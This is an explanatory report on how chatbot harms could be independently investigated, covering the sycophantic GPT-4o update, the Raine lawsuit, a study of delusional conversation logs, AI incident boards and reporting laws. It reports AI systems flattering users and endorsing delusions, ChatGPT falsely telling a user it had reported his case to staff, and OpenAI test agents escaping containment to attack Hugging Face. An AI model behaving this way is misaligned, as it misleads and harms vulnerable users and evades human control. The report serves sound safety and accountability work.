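### The update that made GPT-4o more sycophantic

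OpenAI investigated its own failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May. It had released an update to GPT-4o over 24 and 25 April. By 27 April the company could see that the model was flattering users, fueling their anger and encouraging impulsive actions. It changed the model's hidden instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on 28 April, which took about 24 hours.

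OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to train its models. The model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. This is plausible, since users often prefer agreement, but testing it properly would mean retraining the model with and without each change, which no outsider could do.

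OpenAI's tests before release had missed the problem. The model did well on the standard test sets, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the release checks tested for sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt "slightly off", but OpenAI released it and later called that decision "the wrong call".

The New York Times investigated the same period by interviewing more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Some spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously, according to the reprint in Khaleej Times. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* quotes the Times's finding that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns.

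| | OpenAI's account | The Times's account |
|---|---|---|
| Early warnings | Some expert testers had doubts before the April release | Altman and other leaders received strange emails from users in March; the tone team had concerns |
| Reason for releasing the model | Trial users liked it | Trial users kept coming back |
| What OpenAI lacked | A release test for sycophancy | A view of how many disturbing conversations were taking place |

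Both accounts say that OpenAI put its trial results ahead of its own specialists' judgment. In describing those results, OpenAI's post emphasizes that people liked the model, while the Times emphasizes that they returned to it. Both can be true, since the post says such trials also measure usage patterns. But people may return to a chatbot because it is useful or because they can't stop, so a rise in return visits is poor evidence that a model is good for its users.

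Employees who speak with permission have a reason to protect the company, and some who speak anonymously may have a grievance. The Times's account is best supported where OpenAI admits the same thing. Readers could check more of it against the internal messages and trial data, but OpenAI hasn't published either.

The dates also show that the withdrawn update was only part of the problem. According to the Times investigation, reprinted in the Malaysian newspaper The Star (2025), Altman received emails in March from people who thought ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the Times that these emails first drew the company's attention to the behavior. Brooks's spiral took place in May, after OpenAI had restored the older version. Investigating only why the April release went wrong would have missed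 whatever was already wrong with the model.

OpenAI promised to treat sycophancy and other behavioral problems as reasons to block a release, even when trial results looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers and announce even small updates. Outsiders can see whether it announces updates, but not whether an expert's doubts have stopped a release.

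The Times also found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died, according to the passage quoted in Information for Practice's *'ChatGPT Psychosis'* (2025). One of the dead was the teenager Adam Raine, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*. Altman publicly concluded that there can be serious problems for "a very small percentage of users in mentally fragile states".

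The count shows that Brooks was not an isolated case and that some outcomes were far worse than his. The word "during" does not mean that ChatGPT caused the crises. Altman's remark may be true but not reassuring, since a very small percentage of ChatGPT's users can be hundreds of thousands of people.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco on 26 August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him dangerous information and dissuaded him from telling his parents, according to the encyclopedia article *Raine v. OpenAI*. Adam died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before OpenAI released the sycophantic update, so the update can't have caused his death either.

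The family's first evidence was Adam's own conversations with ChatGPT. Their complaint alleges that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 messages for self-harm content. In its formal answer in November 2025, OpenAI denied responsibility. It said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had gotten around its safeguards, and that he had suicidal thoughts before using the product.

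These are both parties' claims, not court findings, and both could be true. A chatbot can recommend help a hundred times and still give harmful replies in between. If OpenAI's figure is right, a count of crisis referrals like the one California will require could have included more than 100 for Adam, and each would have looked like evidence that a safeguard was working.

The public can't easily judge which side has described the conversations more fairly, because it has seen only excerpts that one side or the other selected. OpenAI objected that the complaint quoted the conversations selectively, and submitted the fuller transcripts to the court under seal to protect sensitive material. Sealing them may be right for the family's privacy.

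Court disclosure, in which each side must hand over relevant documents, could show which systems flagged Adam's messages, whether any employee saw them and what OpenAI knew about the model's weaknesses. Little of this evidence is public. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 wrongful death suits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). No court appears to have ruled since then on whether ChatGPT contributed to Adam's death.

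In a separate federal case that has moved a little further, the estate of a man who killed his mother and then himself claims that ChatGPT drove him to it. The mother's estate is suing in state court. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused to pause the man's case while the state one continued. According to Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al* (2025), Seeborg saw "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve the federal one. The ruling did not decide whether the claims about ChatGPT are true.

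A trial could give the most thorough public account of any of these deaths, because witnesses would testify under oath and face cross-examination. But either case could end in a settlement with no finding, and a verdict would concern only one person and a model that OpenAI has since replaced.

### What outsiders could confirm about the Hugging Face incident

The most extensive outside investigation of an AI incident so far concerned a security incident, not mental health. In July 2026, several models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that OpenAI did not realize its own models were responsible until at least a week after they began misbehaving. By then, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

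OpenAI investigated the Hugging Face breach with the security company CrowdStrike, while Hugging Face worked with its own outside forensic specialists, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's cooperation, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI also invited METR to assess the models' behavior.

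Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the OpenAI/Hugging Face hacking incident and took no payment. They confirmed that OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had coordinated the attack over several days, and 700 agents took part. *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, a notice from Argentina's defense university (UNDEF), reproduces their statement of the investigation's scope.

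METR and Redwood published 91 pages of analysis on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own 37-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Pacifici, 2026) reproduces a statement by the outside investigators that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. Readers can therefore see roughly where the gaps are, which makes the report much easier to trust than one with unmarked redactions.

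But their work mostly covered the week from 7 to 13 July. It did not cover earlier incidents during training, a later breach of OpenAI's own systems, the company's investigation, or its plans to prevent a repeat. Readers therefore have an independent account of what the agents did, but must rely on OpenAI's own account to judge whether it responded well.

OpenAI also revised its public account as evidence came in, later adding that its agents had made limited use of four accounts on other services and that its model Astra was not involved. Dubach argues that such corrections are not a failure of public reporting as long as the company dates and announces them. This seems right, and the chance of later corrections is a reason to be careful with any account published in the first days after an incident.

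Hugging Face had advantages that few chatbot users have. It held records of the attack on its own systems, could afford specialists, and was important enough for OpenAI to want its cooperation. Brooks also had a complete transcript, but when he offered it to OpenAI's support team, they responded with advice about personalization. Both cases leave open who should be able to demand the evidence a company holds.

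### What 19 people's conversations had in common

Comparing many logs can show whether features of one case recur in others. Moore and colleagues compared the logs of 19 participants, spanning 4,761 conversations. They recruited some participants through a survey and received other logs from the Human Line Project. Journalists had corroborated events described in some of the logs.

Elements of Brooks's story were common in the 19 logs. Nine logs involved pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and nine involved discussions of whether AI is sentient. The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient.

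A language model labeled the messages, and two researchers then checked by hand every message it had labeled suicidal or violent. They confirmed 69 of the 81 messages labeled suicidal and 82 of the 133 labeled violent. The table shows how the chatbots responded to the confirmed messages. A response could fall into more than one category.

| Chatbot's response | After suicidal messages | After messages about harming others |
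|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the user's feelings | 66.2% | 59.6% |
| Discouraged harm | 56.4% | 16.7% |
| Encouraged or facilitated harm | 9.9% | 33.3% |

The last figure for violence is uncertain because the paper gives a third in some places and 17% in another. The other figures are also based on small numbers, such as 9.9% of 69 messages, which is about seven. That still shows the failure occurred more than once, and a single reply of this kind can do great damage.

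The 69 suicidal messages are about 0.03% of the messages these users wrote, compared with OpenAI's estimate of 0.05% for all ChatGPT messages. The figures come from different classifiers, and the researchers set theirs to avoid false alarms, so the true shares could be closer or in the opposite order. Even so, people in severe delusional spirals did not mention suicide noticeably more often than users overall. A safeguard that flags only suicidal messages would probably miss much of what went wrong in these conversations.

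The researchers left out logs that showed no evidence of delusions, so the study can't show how often heavy use leads to them. They also had no medical records, and only four participants gave details such as age. GPT-4o accounted for 81% of the conversations, but that may reflect how many people used the model and does not show that it was more dangerous than its competitors.

OpenAI and Google both gave the researchers free use of their models, and OpenAI also supported the research with a gift. OpenAI's support is unlikely to have biased the results in its favor, given how badly its models performed.

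Donated logs can also help researchers test an explanation. In DelusionEval, which replayed parts of these conversations to newer models, Moore and colleagues found that adding 100 earlier messages raised GPT-5.4's rate of delusional replies by about four percentage points. They controlled for the number of such replies already in the conversation, so the model was not merely copying its predecessor's mistakes. The main comparisons between models also kept the same direction when the researchers left out any one participant, so it is less likely that one unusual person produced the result.

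### Did the chatbot cause the harm?

A transcript can prove that a chatbot endorsed a delusion, but an investigator also has to consider what else was happening in the person's life to decide whether this made them ill. In Brooks's case, the evidence that the chatbot contributed is fairly strong. He had no psychiatric history, the delusion developed within the conversation, and he gave it up with help from another chatbot that did not endorse it.

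Other cases are harder to interpret. López González's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a young woman who hoped a chatbot could digitally resurrect her dead brother. The chatbot reassured her, "You're not crazy". She had no history of psychosis, but she was taking prescription stimulants and had slept very little, both of which can contribute to psychosis. The chatbot's reply was plainly bad, but nobody can tell from the log whether she would have become ill without it.

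The Pulitzer Center reports that a mental health worker told a man recovering from a psychotic episode that his experience was consistent with other cases linked to chatbots. Clinicians' opinions of this kind are limited evidence, because the experience could still have had another cause.

Researchers quoted by Columbia Magazine have no reason to think chatbot use alone can cause psychosis. They suspect the reported cases involve people who were already close to serious mental illness. More than a million people worldwide develop schizophrenia or a related disorder each year. ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in late 2025 were about a tenth of the world's population. If they fell ill at the same rate as everyone else, roughly 100,000 of them would develop such a disorder each year even if ChatGPT had no effect.

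Dozens of cases therefore do not prove that chatbots have made psychosis more common. The conversations are better evidence that chatbots contributed to particular cases, because they show the chatbot supplying details and dismissing doubts. A person who was already vulnerable might also have avoided a crisis if the chatbot had responded differently, so vulnerability does not excuse a bad reply.

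### Why the cases can't give a rate

The Times's 50 crises do not establish how common such crises are or how often they lead to hospitalization. Dividing them by 800 million users gives a rate of one in 16 million, but that leaves out every crisis the reporters did not hear about. Nine of the 50 led to hospitalization, but that share, nearly one in five, is probably too high for crises in general because severe cases are much more likely to reach a newspaper.

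Cases become known when someone survives and recognizes what happened, or when a family can open a dead relative's account. Publicity then brings more people forward. The number of wrongful death suits rose from five in November 2025 to at least 12 in February 2026, which may reflect more deaths, more awareness or more lawyers taking such cases.

The collections can't be added together either, because they may include the same people. Brooks and the Human Line Project helped Moore and colleagues find participants, some of whom had already appeared in the press. The Times's count and the Human Line Project's files could also overlap.

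OpenAI's estimate of 560,000 weekly users with possible signs of psychosis or mania is more than 11,000 times the Times's count. OpenAI's figure includes people whom ChatGPT never harmed, and the Times's leaves out everyone its reporters did not find, so the number of people whom the chatbot has made seriously ill could be almost anywhere between the two.

An individual case can, however, reveal chatbot behavior that a company could count. ChatGPT had no way to report a conversation to OpenAI's staff at the time, so every message claiming it had done so was false. If OpenAI still has conversations from May 2025, it could search a random sample for such claims. It could then estimate how many other users received the same false assurance as Brooks, without needing a clinician to judge anyone's state of mind.

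## Who could investigate an incident independently, and with what powers?

No public body in the United States has the job of finding out why a chatbot harmed someone. Courts, attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can force a company to hand over evidence, but they mostly use that power to decide whether the company broke the law. Journalists and academics can ask broader questions, but they depend on what users and companies choose to share. An independent body with legal powers investigates air accidents, and several proposals would create something similar for AI.

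### What an investigator needs, and how quickly it disappears

A transcript shows what the chatbot wrote but rarely why. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that companies keep activity logs, system documentation and information about any tools the model could use. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) adds records of the company's decisions, such as who approved a change and which risks the company had accepted.

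| Evidence | What it can show | How it can be lost |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's memory of the user | What it carried from one conversation to the next | Each new conversation can overwrite it |
| Conversation logs | What both sides wrote, and when | The user deletes them, or the company's retention period ends |
| Hidden instructions and filters | How the company had told the model to behave | The company can change them overnight |
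| Classifier flags | Whether the company's software noticed a problem | The company deletes old scores or replaces the classifier |
| Staff messages and decisions | Who knew, and what they did | Messages expire, and people leave or forget |
| Exact model version | Whether the same conversation goes wrong again | The company retires the model without keeping a working copy |

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) proposes an "order of volatility", which tells investigators what to collect first. A chatbot's memory should come near the top, because it can change whenever the user sends another message. Deleted conversations are also urgent. OpenAI's policy has been to erase them within 30 days, with some exceptions, so they may be gone if a family takes two months to complain.

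Access to the model itself matters because it lets an investigator replay the conversation. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so it can take a hundred replays to show how often the model gives the same bad reply. Repeating the test without the chatbot's memory, or with an older model, can help identify the cause.

A company's own alarms can't be the only trigger for saving evidence. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A credible complaint from a relative should be enough to stop the routine deletion of a user's records.

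### How air accident investigators work

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and significant accidents in other kinds of transport. It handles about 2,500 cases a year with about 400 employees, according to NTSB's *The Party System*, so it relies on experts from the companies involved. An airline and an aircraft manufacturer, for example, can become "parties" to an investigation, and their engineers then help collect facts under an NTSB investigator's direction.

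Parties to an NTSB investigation may not withhold relevant information. NTSB guidance excludes lawyers and anyone representing claimants or insurers, and forbids parties to comment publicly on the possible cause until the board adopts its final report. The parties can propose their own findings, but NTSB staff do the analysis, and the board deliberates in public. The factual reports go into a public file.

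The U.S. Code lets the board compel evidence as well as request it. The board can subpoena witnesses and documents and ask a federal court to enforce the subpoenas. But it can only recommend safety changes, and the Federal Aviation Administration decides whether to turn them into rules.

Under the U.S. Code, no part of a board report may also serve as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. The ban applies to the report containing the board's determination of cause, according to the eCFR, the government's online collection of regulations. Families can still use the underlying facts in court. The ban gives company engineers less reason to treat a safety investigator as an opponent in a lawsuit.

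Under this arrangement, anyone who thinks the board got the cause wrong may be unable to challenge the finding in court. A federal appeals court held that it could not review a probable-cause finding because the finding has no legal consequences, according to Kreindler's *NTSB Crash Investigation Findings Not Subject to Judicial Review*. A chatbot company might reasonably object that such a finding could still ruin its reputation.

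### Proposals for an AI equivalent

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes giving a government agency access to everything it needs to find an incident's root cause. Unlike the NTSB, the agency could also order AI companies to change their safety measures.

*Beyond Training* (2026) favors separating operators, regulators and investigators, and warns that otherwise companies tend to suppress reports or regulators politicize them. It draws on work by Chatzipanagiotis, who wants the European Union to separate incident reporting from liability and create independent investigation authorities. An investigator that had ordered a fix would also have to review its own decision if the fix later failed. For mental health cases, it seems better for an investigator to make recommendations and a separate regulator to issue orders.

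*Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?* (Fox-Sowell) describes a framework for states published by the Aspen Institute. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that members of both parties in Congress introduced a bill in November 2026 for a board covering cybersecurity and AI. An earlier federal body, the Cyber Safety Review Board, had no subpoena power, and the Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025. A new board would need legal powers and some protection from dismissal.

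Other proposals focus on getting incidents reported. The Future Society, a nonprofit, wants a national database so that companies can look for root causes shared by several incidents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025). Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research organization, called for mandatory reporting and a power to investigate serious incidents. Arnold was speaking about AI agents that had escaped containment. Much of the recent interest comes from security failures of that kind, so a board created to study them might not employ any psychiatrists.

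### Where the comparison with air accidents fails

**A board could not investigate every case.** OpenAI estimated that 560,000 people a week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A board with the NTSB's caseload could look into the cases of fewer than one in 200 of the people from a single week, though most of them would have no incident to investigate. It would have to choose cases that might reveal a fault affecting many users. Sidhu and colleagues point out that nobody has settled whether a failure that recurs with many people counts as one incident or many.

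**The cause of harm is harder to establish than in a crash.** Investigators usually know that a crash happened and roughly when, but a delusion may begin before the first worrying message and have several causes. Replaying a conversation can help investigators explain the chatbot's behavior, but they can't rerun the person's experience under different conditions. A chatbot board would therefore need to make separate findings on what the chatbot did, why it did it and whether that contributed to the harm.

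Publishing someone's conversations from a psychotic episode would be cruel, and the prospect of it would discourage others from coming forward. Aviation law offers a precedent for protecting such evidence. The NTSB may not release cockpit voice recordings, and it publishes only the parts of the transcript it considers relevant. A chatbot board could be stricter and publish descriptions instead of quotations.

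The party system might also work less well for chatbot incidents. After a plane crash, the airline, the aircraft manufacturer and the engine manufacturer each have a reason to point out the others' mistakes. But a single company may have built the chatbot's model, run the app and written the safeguards, so no other party would know enough to contradict it. The board would need its own engineers, and perhaps help from outside researchers who have studied the model.

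### What existing investigators can do

| Investigator | What it can compel | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| Civil courts | Relevant documents and sworn testimony | Rulings and trial evidence, unless a judge seals them |
| State attorneys general | Documents and testimony under state law | Complaints, settlements and some supporting evidence |
| FTC | Documents, testimony and answers for industry studies | Complaints, settlements and study reports, without trade secrets |
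| Coroners in England and Wales | Witnesses and documents within their jurisdiction | Findings about a death and warnings to prevent others |
| AI safety institutes in the US and UK | Generally nothing; they rely on agreements with companies | Research, within the terms of those agreements |
| Journalists | Nothing | What they can support, within the limits of defamation and privacy law |
| Academics | Usually nothing; EU law offers some access to platform data | Findings, with protections for participants |

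Courts and attorneys general have the strongest powers, but their cases concern past events. The states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 may have based all their allegations on events before August, when the company introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). The states replied that it was far from clear that the current version was less dangerous. A trial might establish what went wrong with the old version without determining whether the current one is less dangerous.

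The FTC's inquiry into companion chatbots is closer to a safety study. In September 2025 the agency sent orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how they test for harm before and after release, approve characters, make money from users' engagement and warn parents about risks. The FTC (2025) used its "6(b)" authority, which allows wide-ranging studies without a specific law enforcement purpose.

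This inquiry could reveal internal test results that no outsider has seen. But it covers children and teenagers, so it would not explain a case like Allan Brooks's, and it examines companies' general practices rather than the cause of one person's breakdown. It may also be slow. The FTC began a 6(b) study of social media and video services in December 2020 and took nearly four years to report on it. The agency does not appear to have published any findings on chatbots so far, and at the same pace it would do so in mid-2029.

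The FTC opened a separate consumer protection investigation in summer 2026. In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents about safety incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing. According to a source quoted by Curi (2026) in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, each demand ran to more than 50 pages and the agency planned to make executives testify. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that an FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas but declined to say more about the investigation. The investigation followed a series of security incidents, but the documents could include material on distressed users.

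Like an NTSB investigation, a coroner's inquest in England and Wales may not decide anyone's civil or criminal liability. In 2022 a coroner found that online content had contributed "in a more than minimal way" to the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London. The coroner sent warnings to several technology companies, which had 56 days to respond but no duty to follow the coroner's advice. American coroners and medical examiners also determine how people died, but rarely investigate the design of products those people used.

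The European Commission can evaluate general-purpose models and demand information from their developers. Its panel of scientific experts can raise concerns but cannot compel access or require action on its own, according to *The Law of Stop* (2026).

### Would a company have to report one user's suicide or psychosis?

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large AI developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state. Both use nearly the same definition, which has four parts:

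- unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model, causing death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

One suicide or psychotic episode would probably not qualify under SB 53, which limits catastrophic risk to particular dangers, such as weapons and cyberattacks, that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The phrase "out of control" more naturally describes a model that its developer can't stop or contain, though a lawyer might argue that it also covers a chatbot that ignored its safety training. ChatGPT's false claim that it had reported Brooks's case wouldn't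 count either, because it deceived a user, not its developer.

The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" more broadly, including any in which an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to someone's death or serious harm to their health. A suicide could meet that definition, and so could a psychotic episode that put someone in hospital.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act, high-risk systems |
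|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 72 hours | 10 days for a death; 2 days for critical infrastructure; 15 days for most other harm |
| One suicide | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Covered if the system directly or indirectly led to it |
| One psychotic episode | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Covered if the harm is serious and the system led to it |

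General assistants such as ChatGPT are not usually high-risk systems under the EU law, so the deadlines in the table may not apply to them. But developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents "without undue delay". The EU's voluntary code of practice gives signatories 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report serious harm to a person's physical or mental health.

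The reporting rule is weak because it depends on a causal link. A company may have to decide whether its chatbot probably contributed to a death before anyone outside has seen the evidence, and it has little reason to investigate thoroughly. A better rule would require a company to report whenever it learns that a user died or was admitted to hospital soon after conversations about suicide or delusions. As with reports of drug side effects, filing one would not be an admission of fault, and the investigator could decide which reports deserved attention.

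Reporting doesn't guarantee an outside investigation. The EU rules require companies to investigate incidents themselves, but providers of AI systems have no specific duty to report the result, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026). A business that uses a high-risk system must notify the system's provider before the authorities. *The Law of Stop* recommends notifying both at once, which would let an authority order the provider to preserve evidence sooner.

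Curi reports that in October 2026 a federal task force announced that all AI companies must immediately report and fix incidents. The announcement followed the task force's discovery of what it called Anthropic's "fraudulent" use of government systems, so it probably wasn't made with users' mental health in mind. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that even California, which already has a reporting law, needs to ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government.

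### Protection for researchers and whistleblowers

Outside researchers in the United States have little legal protection when they test chatbots without permission. A company can close a tester's account for breaking its terms of use, and might threaten to sue. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research. But checking whether a chatbot endorses delusions may not count as security research, and the policy doesn't stop a company from suing.

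More than 100 researchers and others signed an open letter in March 2024 asking AI companies for a "safe harbor", a promise not to punish good-faith testing. A law could make that promise enforceable while requiring testers to protect private data and avoid involving real users in crisis. Testers need far less legal protection to test a chatbot with an invented user than to obtain somebody else's conversations.

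The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved academic researchers request non-public data from very large platforms and search engines to study systemic risks. ChatGPT is now in that group, so researchers may soon be able to ask for data on how it responds to people in distress. OpenAI could object that a request would expose trade secrets or create a security risk, but it would have to propose another way to provide the data.

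Employees know things that an investigator can't learn from tests or transcripts. SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of that law, and requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. It would probably not protect an employee who raised concerns about a chatbot's effect on a few vulnerable users. California's general whistleblower law could help if the employee reasonably believed that the company was breaking another law, for example by ignoring its required suicide protocol.

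That general law covers reports to the government or a supervisor, but not leaks to a newspaper. An employee who contacts a reporter therefore takes a bigger risk, even though a newspaper may be the only organization investigating. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill introduced in May 2025, was broader than SB 53. It covered reports of a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public health.

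### Who may release a dead user's conversations?

A living user can usually download their own conversations and give them to an investigator, as Brooks did. Californians can also ask many businesses for the personal information those businesses hold about them. The state's attorney general has interpreted personal information to include inferences a business has drawn about a person, so a request might cover a classifier's output labeling someone suicidal.

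The rules are less clear after a death. Most US states have adopted a version of a model law on digital property. It gives priority to instructions the user left through an online tool, then to a will, and then to the company's terms of service. An executor normally needs the user's consent to get the contents of private electronic communications, but can get other digital records more easily.

Lawmakers wrote these rules with email in mind, and it is unclear whether chatbot conversations count as private communications or as other records. If they are private communications, a family may get nothing without the dead person's consent. Otherwise, the company may have to release them unless the user objected in advance. A teenager is unlikely to have left instructions and, in most states, is too young to make a will.

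Relatives may find the conversations on an unlocked phone or obtain them through a lawsuit. Under British law, when a child dies, a coroner can also ask the communications regulator, Ofcom, to obtain information from online services about the child's use of them. A 2025 law added a power to require companies to preserve that information. Whether these rules cover a particular chatbot depends on its features.

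Families should not have unlimited control over publication, because the dead person may have written about abuse by a relative or revealed a friend's secret. It would be safer for an independent investigator to read the complete record even if the family objects, consult the family before releasing anything, and publish only what readers need to understand the failure. The investigator should withhold any description of a suicide method, no matter who asks for it.

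### A worked example

In this invented case, a state has created a small review board with subpoena power. The service is again Example Chat, which has just switched to its new model, M5.

In late May 2027, a 31-year-old user called Daniel comes to believe that traffic lights carry instructions for him. Example Chat's replies affirm this belief and help him interpret the instructions. A hospital admits him with mania on 8 June, and his sister contacts the board on 14 June.

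In the first week, the board orders Example Chat to preserve Daniel's conversations, memory notes and classifier flags, along with both recent models, their hidden instructions and any staff messages about him. The board doesn't show these records to his sister. It receives far more reports than it can investigate, but it accepts this one because Daniel's illness was serious and a new model may have introduced a fault that affects others.

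**Consent.** Three weeks later, Daniel's doctors consider him well enough to decide what happens to his records. He lets the board's investigators and two outside psychiatrists read his conversations and medical notes. If he had refused, the board could still have tested M5 with invented users. If he had died, it would have used its subpoena power and consulted his family.

To find the fault, investigators have Example Chat's engineers explain the system without the company's lawyers in the room. They learn that the memory feature had saved the traffic light messages as a fact about Daniel's life, not as something he believed. The board replays the conversation from its midpoint 100 times in each of three setups.

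| Setup | Replays in which the chatbot endorsed the delusion |
|---|---|
| M5 with memory | 62 |
| M5 without memory | 21 |
| Previous model, M4, with memory | 24 |

The differences are too large to be due to chance. Combining M5 with the memory notes made a bad reply much more likely than using M5 without the notes or the older model with them. Before finishing its final report, the board recommends that Example Chat stop saving such beliefs as facts. The NTSB can also issue urgent recommendations during an investigation.

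**Judging the harm.** The psychiatrists learn that Daniel had slept about three hours a night for a week before his first strange message. They conclude that the chatbot probably made his episode worse, but can't tell whether he would have become ill without it.

**Looking for others.** The board's software, running on the company's own machines, searches the memory notes of 100,000 randomly chosen weekly users. Clinicians check redacted versions of the notes it flags and confirm 30 in which the chatbot had saved an apparent delusion as fact. About 15,000 of Example Chat's 50 million weekly users may therefore have such a note, with a 95% range of roughly 10,000 to 21,000. The true number could be higher if the software missed some. The figure doesn't mean that 15,000 people came to harm.

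**Publication.** Example Chat gets two weeks to correct factual errors in the draft, but it can't edit the board's analysis. The board publishes its report on 1 November, 20 weeks after the sister's complaint. The report lists the evidence the board could not obtain. It doesn't name Daniel or quote his messages. Example Chat has 60 days to state publicly whether it will follow the recommendations. Daniel can't use the board's conclusions in a lawsuit for damages, but he can use his own conversations and the memory notes.
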